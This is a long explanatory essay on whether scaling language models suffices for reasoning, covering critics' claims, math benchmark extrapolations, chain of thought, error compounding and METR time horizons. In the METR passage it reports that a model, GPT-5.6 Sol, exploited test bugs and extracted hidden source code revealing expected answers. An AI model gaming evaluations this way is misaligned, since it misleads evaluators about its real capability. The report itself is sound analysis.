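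Chain of thought makes this dispute harder to settle. Nye and colleagues' scratchpad models manipulated symbols in an obvious sense when they did addition, but they had learned the steps from examples. LeCun could say this shows that symbol manipulation can be learned, while Marcus could say it shows that the model needed symbols all along.

Kambhampati would keep the language model and add an external verifier, a program that checks the model's plans. The model generates a plan, the verifier reports any errors, and the model tries again. Developers of reasoning models also use automatic checks, but mostly during training. In Kambhampati's scheme the verifier stays in place when people use the system, and the guarantee that a plan works comes from the verifier, not the model. This is the least radical of the proposals, and it only works for problems somebody can write a checker for.

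Investors now take several of these ideas seriously. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* lists world models, neurosymbolic AI and systems that rely purely on reinforcement learning among the approaches competing with large language models.

### Which claims a result could test

None of these critics firmly predicted that the loss would stop falling. Marcus said only that the scaling laws might not hold forever. Narayanan and Kapoor's concern about the supply of training text comes close to such a prediction, but it is not about the scaling laws themselves.

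Claims about particular tasks are easier to test. In 2018 Marcus wrote that deep learning had little to offer on commonsense questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. He also proposed harder challenges, such as answering open-ended questions about any video, passing a school science test, using what was learned in one game to play another, and assembling IKEA shelves from the instructions. These tasks are concrete, but he offered them as research goals and did not predict that deep learning would still be failing at them by a given date. Neither his 2022 claim about truthfulness and reasoning nor LeCun's 2023 claim about reasoning and planning included a benchmark or deadline. Kambhampati's claim can be tested on any planning problem where a program can check the answer.

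Chollet was the only critic to respond to a forecast with both a number and a deadline. In June 2024 Patel asked him whether the largest model a year later might score 80% on ARC, and Chollet was "pretty skeptical". In the same answer he allowed that it could happen, but said that a model trained on millions of similar puzzles would still be relying on memorisation. His forecast could therefore be wrong without refuting his view of language models, because that view concerns how a model achieves a score as much as the score itself.

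Cost is a small part of these arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the demand for cheaper models. Marcus warned that tens of billions of dollars invested in self-driving cars might be wasted, but only because he thought scaling might not make the cars safe.

Most of the critics' writing is about whether the approach can ever reach human-level generality. LeCun put it most plainly in a May 2022 post, *Human Level AI* (LeCun, 2022). He wrote that scaling helps and is necessary, but is not sufficient because some fundamental concepts are missing. Since nobody knows how many, he declined to predict when human-level AI would arrive. His claim sets no deadline, but a system that reached human-level AI through scaling alone would disprove it. Bender and Koller's claim is even harder to test, because people would first have to agree on what counts as understanding.

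In his 2022 essay, Marcus limits his claim to scaling and hedges it with "may" and "perhaps", although people often remember the title as a prediction that AI would stop improving. Near the end he writes that he feels some optimism about AI for the first time in 40 years, because hybrid systems are finally gaining support. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. That fairly describes most of it, but he had also suggested that returns were already diminishing on reasoning and truthfulness, which can be checked without waiting for AGI.

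LeCun's "doomed" is easy to misread in a similar way. In February 2023 he said that the language models of the time were useful as writing aids but that people should use them for "not much more". He also said that better systems would come but would not be autoregressive. His claim about how people should use the models is much easier to check than his claim that the whole design is doomed.

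## Mathematics: the 2021 extrapolations and what followed

In 2021 two research groups estimated how large a model would have to be to solve a class of maths problems, something the critics rarely did for any kind of problem. Each group had written a new test, measured how scores rose with model size, and extrapolated to the size needed for a respectable score. Both sizes were far beyond what any developer could build, yet much smaller models soon reached those scores. Maths suits this kind of forecast because a program can compare a model's final answer with the correct one, so nobody has to decide whether the model really understands.

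### A model with 10³⁵ parameters

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. In one of the easier problems, Tom has one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the solver must count the different pairs he can choose (the answer is 7). A few university students tried 20 problems each. One who disliked maths solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

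The researchers trained four versions of GPT-2, with 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 23 gigabytes of maths exercises and then on MATH's own training problems. Accuracy rose from 5.4% for the smallest model to 6.9% for the largest. They estimated that if the log-linear trend continued, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to score 40%, about 6 × 10²³ times as many as GPT-3 had.

Their estimate is easy to reproduce from the two end points:

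1. Going from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters is a 15-fold increase, or 1.18 tenfold increases (the base-10 logarithm of 15).
2. Accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points, which makes 1.28 points per tenfold increase.
3. A score of 40% is 33.1 points above 6.9%, so it takes about 26 more tenfold increases.
4. Multiplying 1.5 × 10⁹ parameters by 10²⁶ gives 1.5 × 10³⁵.

The result depends heavily on the 1.5-point gain, which chance alone could easily shift by half a point because MATH has only 5,000 test problems. The same calculation gives about 10²⁹ parameters for a gain of 2 points and about 10⁴⁸ for a gain of 1 point. All of these sizes are impossible, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the practical conclusion, but the exponent of 35 is only a rough estimate.

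Hendrycks and colleagues also stated the conclusion conditionally, writing that "if trends continue", progress on MATH would require new algorithms from the wider research community.

### The same exercise for school problems

Seven months later, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It is a set of 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps, and they thought a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every one. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models (trained them further) on problems with written solutions and gave the models a calculator. They extended the trend in scores across model sizes, "naively" as they put it, and estimated that reaching 80% would take 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 has.

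They used this number to argue for a better method, which they already had. They trained a second model, called a verifier, to estimate whether a solution was correct. The first model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the verifier picked one. With a verifier, a model of 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model of 175 billion, so the verifier improved performance about as much as a 30-fold increase in size.

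Cobbe and colleagues also had evidence that written steps helped. When they trained the 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues had found the opposite on the harder MATH problems. Their largest GPT-2 model scored 5.3% when it wrote a full solution first and 6.9% when it answered directly. They suspected that early mistakes derailed the rest of the solution, and expected written solutions to help once models made fewer mistakes.

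They also tested GPT-3, which scored 5.2%. But the eight solved examples in its prompt contained only final answers, because full solutions would have taken too much space. By then, hobbyists had been getting GPT-3 to write out its working for about eight months, as the ‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory shows.

### What changed in 2022

Wei and colleagues tried their eight worked examples on several families of models. The largest was Google's PaLM, with versions of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. On GSM8K, PaLM 540B scored 17.9% when the examples contained only answers and 56.9% when they showed the working. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 rose from 15.6% to 46.9%. Scores barely rose on problems that needed only one operation, as one would expect if the steps help by breaking a problem up.

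They then tested which feature of the prompt was responsible, using LaMDA, another Google model, with 137 billion parameters. It scored 6.5% with ordinary examples and 14.3% with worked ones. Having the model write a row of dots before its answer, which added tokens but no content, gave 6.4%. Putting the reasoning after the answer gave 6.1%, and writing only an equation gave 5.4%. So the gain came from writing the reasoning in words before the answer. The exact wording mattered less, since worked examples written by two other people also beat the ordinary prompt by a wide margin.

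*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the examples with "Let's think step by step". Once the model had written its reasoning, it was prompted again for the final answer. A later version of GPT-3 improved from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. The same model scored 15.6% when given eight examples without working and 48.7% when given eight with working. Since a single sentence cannot teach arithmetic, most of the ability must already have been in the model. The sentence did not improve the model's results on commonsense questions.

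A model that writes one solution usually picks the most likely token at each point. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) instead has the model pick tokens partly at random, write many solutions, and return the most common final answer. With 40 solutions per problem, PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.9% to 74.4%. This required no further training and no verifier, but it used about 40 times the test-time compute. Voting works because a problem usually has many possible wrong answers and only one right one, so incorrect solutions rarely reach the same answer.

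In June 2022 Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, combined all this with better data. They continued PaLM's training on 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, and called the result Minerva. It wrote out its steps and had no calculator. These are the scores on MATH:

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one solution | Minerva, majority vote |
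|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The 62-billion-parameter version passed the 40% mark 15 months after Hendrycks and colleagues had put it at 10³⁵ parameters.

Professional forecasters were also too cautious. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the MATH paper, commissioned predictions through the forecasting platform Hypermind. The forecasters expected the best score to reach about 13% by June 2022 and about 50% by 2025, which was faster progress than Steinhardt had expected. Their forecast allowed for new methods, unlike the log-linear estimate, but Minerva still reached the score they expected for 2025 three years early.

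### Dividing the credit

On GSM8K, written steps made the largest difference, adding 39 points to PaLM 540B's score. Voting added another 17.5. Specialised data made little difference, raising the model's score from 56.5% to 58.8% in Lewkowycz and colleagues' comparison.

On MATH, by contrast, the extra training raised the largest model's score from 8.8% to 33.6%, and voting added another 16.7 points. PaLM was given the same prompt with worked solutions, so the table cannot show how much the steps contributed. But PaLM 540B scored lower than the smallest Minerva model, so steps and size were not enough by themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues had similarly found in 2021 that training on their maths exercises helped about as much as a 130-fold increase in parameters.

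Model size still mattered a great deal once the other improvements were in place. When each model generated one solution per problem, the largest Minerva model scored more than twice as high as the smallest. This probably understates the effect of size, because the largest model was trained on only 26 billion tokens of the new training mix and the smallest on 164 billion.

I would not read these figures as fixed shares, because voting's contribution depends on what the model could already do. Voting added 11 points to the smallest Minerva model's score and almost 17 to the largest's.

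### Why the extrapolations failed

Both groups kept the method fixed and varied only the size of the model. The MATH estimate failed because researchers changed the method, but it predicted the effect of size alone quite well. Extending its trend to 540 billion parameters gives about 10%, and PaLM, a model of that size, scored 8.8%. The comparison is rough because PaLM had worked examples in its prompt but lacked the specialised training.

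A better method can also change how much a model gains from being larger. Between 8 and 540 billion parameters, PaLM's GSM8K score rose by about 7 points per tenfold increase in size without written steps, and by about 29 points with them. Extrapolating to a score of 80% gives about 3 × 10²⁰ parameters without written steps and 3.4 trillion with them, which is only about six times the size of PaLM 540B. The 3.4 trillion figure is no more reliable than the 2021 estimates, but it shows that a better method can reduce the required size from one that is impossible to build to one that is possible but expensive.

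These results do not clearly favor either side. Hendrycks and colleagues said that larger models would not be enough and new algorithms would be needed, and a critic of scaling can fairly say that they were right. But the changes were modest. They consisted of worked examples, a vote among the model's answers, and more text about mathematics. None of them required a new architecture or explicit rules, and all of them worked much better on large models. Anyone who expected slow progress because of the 10³⁵-parameter estimate was badly wrong.

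### Did the ability appear suddenly?

Writing out steps either did not help the smallest models or made them worse. With worked examples in the prompt, PaLM 8B's score on GSM8K fell from 4.9% to 4.1%, and the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model's fell from 4.0% to 2.4%. Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. Even PaLM 62B, asked how many 6-inch pieces could be cut from 4 feet of wire, multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. PaLM 540B first converted the feet to inches and correctly answered 8.

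This finding is about prompting rather than training. Cobbe and colleagues' model had only 6 billion parameters and benefited greatly from written steps, but they had trained it on thousands of worked solutions and given it a calculator. A small model can therefore learn to use written steps on easy enough problems, even if eight examples in a prompt aren't enough to teach it.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) define an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack. They argue that nobody can predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models. If so, Hendrycks and colleagues' method was unsound, because models of up to 1.5 billion parameters could not have shown what larger ones would do. By the same reasoning, optimists can't use small models to show that larger ones will gain a new ability.

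In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the sudden jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has five digits and earns credit only if all five are right. If the chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance of a correct answer rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, so the model's smooth improvement looks like a sudden jump in its score.

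The GSM8K results partly support them. PaLM's scores with written steps were 4.1%, 29.9% and 56.9%, and the two increases are nearly equal when model size is plotted on a logarithmic axis. That looks like a steep line without a sudden jump between the two larger models. GPT-3's gain seems more dramatic, from 2.4% at 6.7 billion parameters to 46.9% at 175 billion. But there is no model in between, and Kojima and colleagues point out that the largest version had newer fine-tuning data than the smaller ones, so some of the jump may not be due to size.

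The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that continuous measures smooth out some jumps in performance but not others. For example, training runs that differ only in their random seed can fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without. Even when a hidden measure improves smoothly, it is little help in predicting when models will start getting the answers right.

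### Had the models seen the answers?

Models might have scored well because of contamination, meaning that the test problems, or near copies of them, were in their training data. This suspicion is reasonable for MATH because its problems come from well-known competitions and are available online, and because Minerva was trained on web pages full of mathematics.

Contamination cannot explain the improvement on GSM8K in 2022. Kojima and colleagues report that their main model used data up to June 2021. The GSM8K problems were written specially for the test, and Cobbe and colleagues did not publish them until that October. Adding the extra sentence to the prompt also raised the model's score from 10.4% to 40.7% without changing its parameters or anything it had memorised.

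The evidence is less decisive for Minerva. A model reproducing a memorised answer would usually get it right the first time, so the large benefit from voting suggests that Minerva was doing something else. Lewkowycz and colleagues also compiled 272 university-level problems from MIT course materials, though these were public too. The largest model scored 17.6% on them with one solution and 30.8% with voting, while PaLM scored 7.1%. The paper also shows Minerva correctly answering a question from Poland's national exam of May 2022, only a month before the paper came out, but this is a single example chosen by Lewkowycz and colleagues. Contamination may well have raised Minerva's score on MATH, but I doubt it accounts for most of the improvement.

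None of this answers Chollet's objection about memorised templates, since a model could apply one to a problem it has never seen.

### From school problems to olympiads

In late 2023 a model with 1.3 billion parameters scored above 80% on GSM8K, which the 2021 trend had implied would require a model nearly eight million times larger. *TinyGSM* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5, a much larger model, generated word problems in the style of GSM8K together with solutions in Python. Training on these raised the small model's score from 44.6% to 68.2%, and adding a verifier raised it to 81.5%. Much of this performance depended on the larger model's data, and the small model was trained intensively for one kind of test. The result is therefore better evidence of the resources needed to transfer a known skill to a model than of those needed to develop it in the first place.

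Researchers have since turned to much harder problems. *MathNet*, released in April 2026, contains 30,676 olympiad-level problems from 47 countries in 17 languages. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro solved 78.4% of the test problems and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 69.3%. Both models have since had successors, so these scores are best treated as a lower bound for late 2026. The problems come from two decades of past competitions, and some may have been in the models' training data. Even so, these scores are far higher than those of 2021, when the largest GPT-2 model solved only about 4% of the hardest problems in MATH, which came from contests well below olympiad level.

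## Whether errors compound as answers grow longer

LeCun bases his claim that autoregressive models are "doomed" on a calculation. In his Harvard slides, e is the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.001, a 1,000-token answer is correct about 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about 0.005% of the time. Reasoning models often write chains of 10,000 tokens or more, so at that error rate they should almost never solve a problem that takes them that long. For an even chance of a correct answer at 10,000 tokens, e would have to be below 0.00007.

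### Independent and final errors

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so each token carries the same risk whatever came before it, and that errors are final, so no later token can correct them. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether real systems fit these assumptions. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that independence is a strong assumption.

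Dropping the assumption that errors are independent does not by itself stop them from compounding. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements in which only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant parts of the text, while the rest become more predictable as the text grows. Suppose only one token in ten can go wrong, and each of those has a 1% chance of doing so. The average risk per token is still 0.001, and a 10,000-token answer is still correct only about 0.004% of the time. Long answers fare better only if the number of risky tokens grows more slowly than the answer does. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that this can happen, because a task may contain a limited number of real decisions however long the answer is.

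The assumption that errors are final matters more. A wrong token in a finished contract stays wrong until somebody edits it, but in a chain of thought the model can write a wrong line, detect the mistake and try another approach, which researchers call backtracking. Reinforcement learning often checks only the final answer, so a chain with a corrected mistake earns the same reward as one with no mistakes.

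### Adding recovery to the formula

Suppose a model that is on track goes wrong with probability e at each step, and a model that is off track gets back with probability r. If p is the probability that it is on track now, the probability at the next step is:

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)r

After many steps this probability stops changing, because the model is as likely to leave the track as to return to it. That happens when pe = (1 − p)r, which gives:

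p = r/(e + r)

With e = 0.001 and r = 0.01, the model takes 100 steps on average to recover from a mistake, but it is on track 91% of the time. That figure is the same after 1,000 steps or a million. If r is only 0.001, the same as e, the model is still on track half the time. The probability falls towards zero only when r is zero, as in LeCun's formula.

Some mistakes can't be repaired, such as deleting the only copy of a file or handing in a wrong answer. LeCun's formula still holds if e counts only these mistakes. If one mistake in a hundred is irreparable, e falls from 0.001 to 0.00001, and the model has a 90% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one. At 100,000 steps, the chance falls to 37%. Recovery therefore makes the decay much slower, but doesn't stop it unless the model can repair every kind of mistake.

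### What models do with their own mistakes

The forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* explains that a language model carries no hidden state from one token to the next. A mistake therefore persists only as text, and later forward passes may correct it or build on it.

Errors tended to compound in older models. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) examines the mismatch between training, in which a model continues human text, and use, in which it continues its own. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the total error would grow in proportion to the length of the text. The measurements showed that it grew faster than that.

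Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested newer models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models did the first turn almost perfectly. But without a chain of thought, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have stayed above 50% for 68 turns.

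To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' record of their earlier answers. When the record contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the researchers inserted, the less accurate the models became, and this effect was no smaller in larger models. This is worse than LeCun's formula assumes, because the error rate e rises after a mistake.

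By contrast, the accuracy of reasoning versions of Qwen3 at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. But the chains of thought that Sinha and colleagues inspected did not refer back to those answers, so the models seem to have ignored the mistakes rather than corrected them. An answer also counted as accurate if the model added correctly to a wrong total. The experiment is good evidence that earlier mistakes need not make later ones more likely, but it does not measure r.

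The researchers also gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 handled at most six words, while R1, the reasoning model built from it, handled more than 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. Assuming the models corrected none of their mistakes, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude's about one in 1,900.

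Sinha and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion from the same mathematics that LeCun uses. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% increases that number from 69 to 693, even though the gain looks negligible on a short test.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, added error correction from outside the model. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves, and reasoning models working alone fail with far fewer disks.

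They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that is not a reasoning model, and asked for one move at a time:

1. The prompt gives the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the position it leads to.
2. The software discards any reply that is too long or in the wrong format, since such replies often contain confused reasoning.
3. It keeps sampling replies until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.

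The run finished without an error. The arithmetic of voting shows why such a small model was enough. If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree with each other, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k), where k is the required lead. With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion steps, and the whole run succeeds 99.9% of the time. Without voting, the chance of success would be below 10^−450. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer puzzle would need slightly more votes per move.

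Voting works because the errors are largely independent. LeCun's formula makes the same assumption when it predicts that a single long attempt will probably fail. If the model made the same mistake every time, the wrong answer would win the vote. In two test runs on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong in both. Some errors in the full run were correlated, though, and one step took 18 rounds of voting.

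Voting on every move also matters. Sinha and colleagues found that voting on whole answers barely increased the length their models could handle. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps each vote covers, because long answers rarely match exactly.

The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, and few real projects come with that work already done. A short program could also solve the puzzle. The surrounding software, not the autoregressive model, corrected the errors, as LeCun could point out. But this limits his conclusion to models working alone, and people increasingly use models inside such software.

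### From tokens to whole tasks

It is hard to say at which token a week of programming went wrong, but METR can measure how success changes with the length of a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. An AI agent then attempts each task, normally six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which we can write as:

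ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b ln t

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and a and b are fitted for each agent. (METR uses base-2 logarithms, which only rescales b.) The 50% horizon is the t at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

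Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a human. This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens. The 50% horizon becomes a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work therefore has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord thought the curve's good fit suggested that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

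Under Ord's half-life model, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's original task suite gave an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of only 0.09. With that 50% horizon, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

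This is less clear evidence against the half-life model than it looks, because both horizons come from the same fitted curve. Zhao (2026) notes in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this type of curve fixes their ratio at 4^(−1/b). A ratio of 0.25 means that b is 1, and Opus 4.5's ratio means that b is about 0.6. Results on very long tasks can therefore change the 80% horizon by changing b, even if the agent's record on short tasks stays the same.

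*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) compared METR's method with a version that uses the same b for every agent. The shared b predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. It also gives every agent the same ratio, so part of the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 may be noise.

### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

Ord withdrew his hypothesis in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis based on the Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, that sets how the risk of failure changes during a task. The risk is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is lower. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. Ord had already noticed in 2025 that people do better on long tasks than a constant risk would predict. They succeeded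 about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, where a constant risk would give about 6%.

But the risk can seem to fall even when it is constant within every task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 8 hours on half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the rest. Its average success is 58% on one-hour tasks, 45% on two-hour tasks and 36% on four-hour tasks. A single constant risk that gave 58% at one hour would give 34% at two hours and 12% at four. The average falls more slowly because the successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easier tasks.

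METR's data suggest that tasks do differ this much. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, all six attempts at a task would have the same result only about 3% of the time. So the agent fails many long tasks consistently, rather than through chance errors that build up as it works.

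Zhao proves that a curve of success against task length cannot show whether the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, and uses repeated attempts instead. If the risk is constant, a model is as likely to succeed twice at one task as once at a task twice as long. In METR's data, no model's confidence interval clearly indicated a falling risk. For the five most capable models in the older data, the intervals indicated a rising risk, but the same pattern would appear if tasks' difficulty for AI grew faster than the time they take humans. In the newer data, the effect was no longer clear for any of the leading models once Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. It remains unclear whether the risk rises or falls during a task, and Zhao's result depends on assumptions that cannot be verified with these data.

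The uncertainty matters most for work that demands high reliability. Ord reports that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but the 99% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's.

### The trend and its ceiling

Horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's 50% horizons as 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or a doubling every 4.7 months. METR's first paper reported a doubling time of 7 months. In January, using a larger task suite, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024 and 196 days over the whole series. These estimates date from before March, when METR corrected a mistake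 in its fitting method.

Doublings of the time horizon may not all represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. Much of the increase from GPT-4 to o1 fell within this 2-to-30-minute range. They don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

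The most recent estimates are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, has a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR warns that its suite cannot reliably measure anything longer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. The critique *How to game the METR plot* had already noted that only 14 tasks covered the one-to-four-hour range, where the leading models of 2025 fell.

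GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was also hard to measure because the model exploited bugs in the tests. METR (2026) caught it extracting hidden source code that revealed an expected answer. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that its horizon was 11.3 hours if such attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. Excluding these attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust.

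In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

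### What is left of the argument

LeCun's formula correctly describes a single attempt in which nothing can repair a mistake. It doesn't show that autoregressive models are doomed, because it sets no lower limit on the error rate e. If Ord's original model were right, the growth from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 would mean that the risk of failure per minute of human work had fallen to 1/180 of what it was. If e is small enough, a model can still succeed at tasks of practical length, even though its chance of success falls exponentially as they get longer. People also fail more often at longer tasks, so this pattern alone doesn't show that a system has the wrong design.

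A narrower version of the argument still holds. At any given time, an agent's chance of success falls with the length of the task, and the length it can handle with 99% reliability is far shorter than its 50% horizon. Mistakes are most dangerous where they are hard to detect, because neither the model nor the surrounding software can fix a mistake that goes unnoticed. If so, agents should do worst on long tasks that give them little feedback. METR's November results on judgment fit that prediction, but they also fit a simpler explanation, which is that RL is harder to apply where no program can check the answer.

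## What written steps add to a transformer's computation

In LeCun's formula, every extra token is another chance to make an error, but it also gives the network another run, and some computations need many runs. Theorists have worked out which problems a transformer can't solve in a single run, and how many written steps it needs to solve them.

### Following a ball under five cups

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network in which a stack of layers processes all the tokens of a text in parallel. In each layer, a mechanism called attention combines the information at one position with information from earlier positions. A result computed in one layer is available only to the layers above it. A network with 60 layers can therefore do at most 60 successive rounds of work, each using the result of the one before. A longer text increases the work in each round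 without adding rounds.

Suppose a ball is under cup 2 in a row of five. Someone swaps cups 2 and 5, then 5 and 1, then 1 and 3, then 3 and 4. The ball moves to 5, 1, 3 and finally 4. A model that writes these positions down needs one lookup per token. It reads the last position, finds the next swap and writes the new position. It can follow a thousand swaps with the same few layers, because each number it writes becomes input to the first layer.

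Without written steps, the obvious method uses one layer per swap. A faster method combines neighbouring swaps in pairs, turning each pair into a single rearrangement of the cups, then combines those rearrangements in pairs, and so on. Eight swaps take three rounds, and doubling the number of swaps adds only one more round. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, while the number of layers is fixed.

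He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on a problem of this kind, in which the network must combine a sequence of rearrangements drawn from a set of 60. During training, the researchers supplied the correct running result at every position. In a single pass, a two-layer network could keep track of about 8 rearrangements, a four-layer network about 30 and an eight-layer network about 110. On much longer sequences, the networks' answers were no better than guesses. Networks that wrote down the running result after each rearrangement solved every length up to 128, the longest tested.

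### The theorems

Theorists study what a single forward pass cannot do by comparing it with a circuit of simple logic gates. Circuits in the relevant class, TC⁰, have a fixed number of layers regardless of input length. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and some gates output the majority value of their inputs. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that such circuits can reproduce any single forward pass of a transformer that stores its numbers with limited precision.

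The cup problem belongs to a class called NC¹, in which circuit depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most computer scientists believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. The claim that one pass cannot handle arbitrarily many swaps depends on this being true.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, then asked how much a transformer gains from writing tokens before it answers. The gain depends on how the number of written steps grows with n, the length of the input:

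| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little more, and they know of no concrete problem where it helps |
| About n | Anything that needs a fixed set of states updated once per symbol, such as the cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The positive results in the last two rows assume a slightly idealised transformer. Its attention spreads equally over the positions it selects, and the transformer can normalise part of its internal state separately from the rest. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would probably take too much computation to be practical.

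Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, applied the same reasoning to two kinds of school mathematics problem, arithmetic expressions with brackets and systems of linear equations. They simplified both by using only the whole numbers below a fixed prime. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer of fixed depth can answer all such problems directly unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. But a five-layer transformer of constant size can solve any of the arithmetic problems by writing out the steps, and a four-layer one can do the same for the equations.

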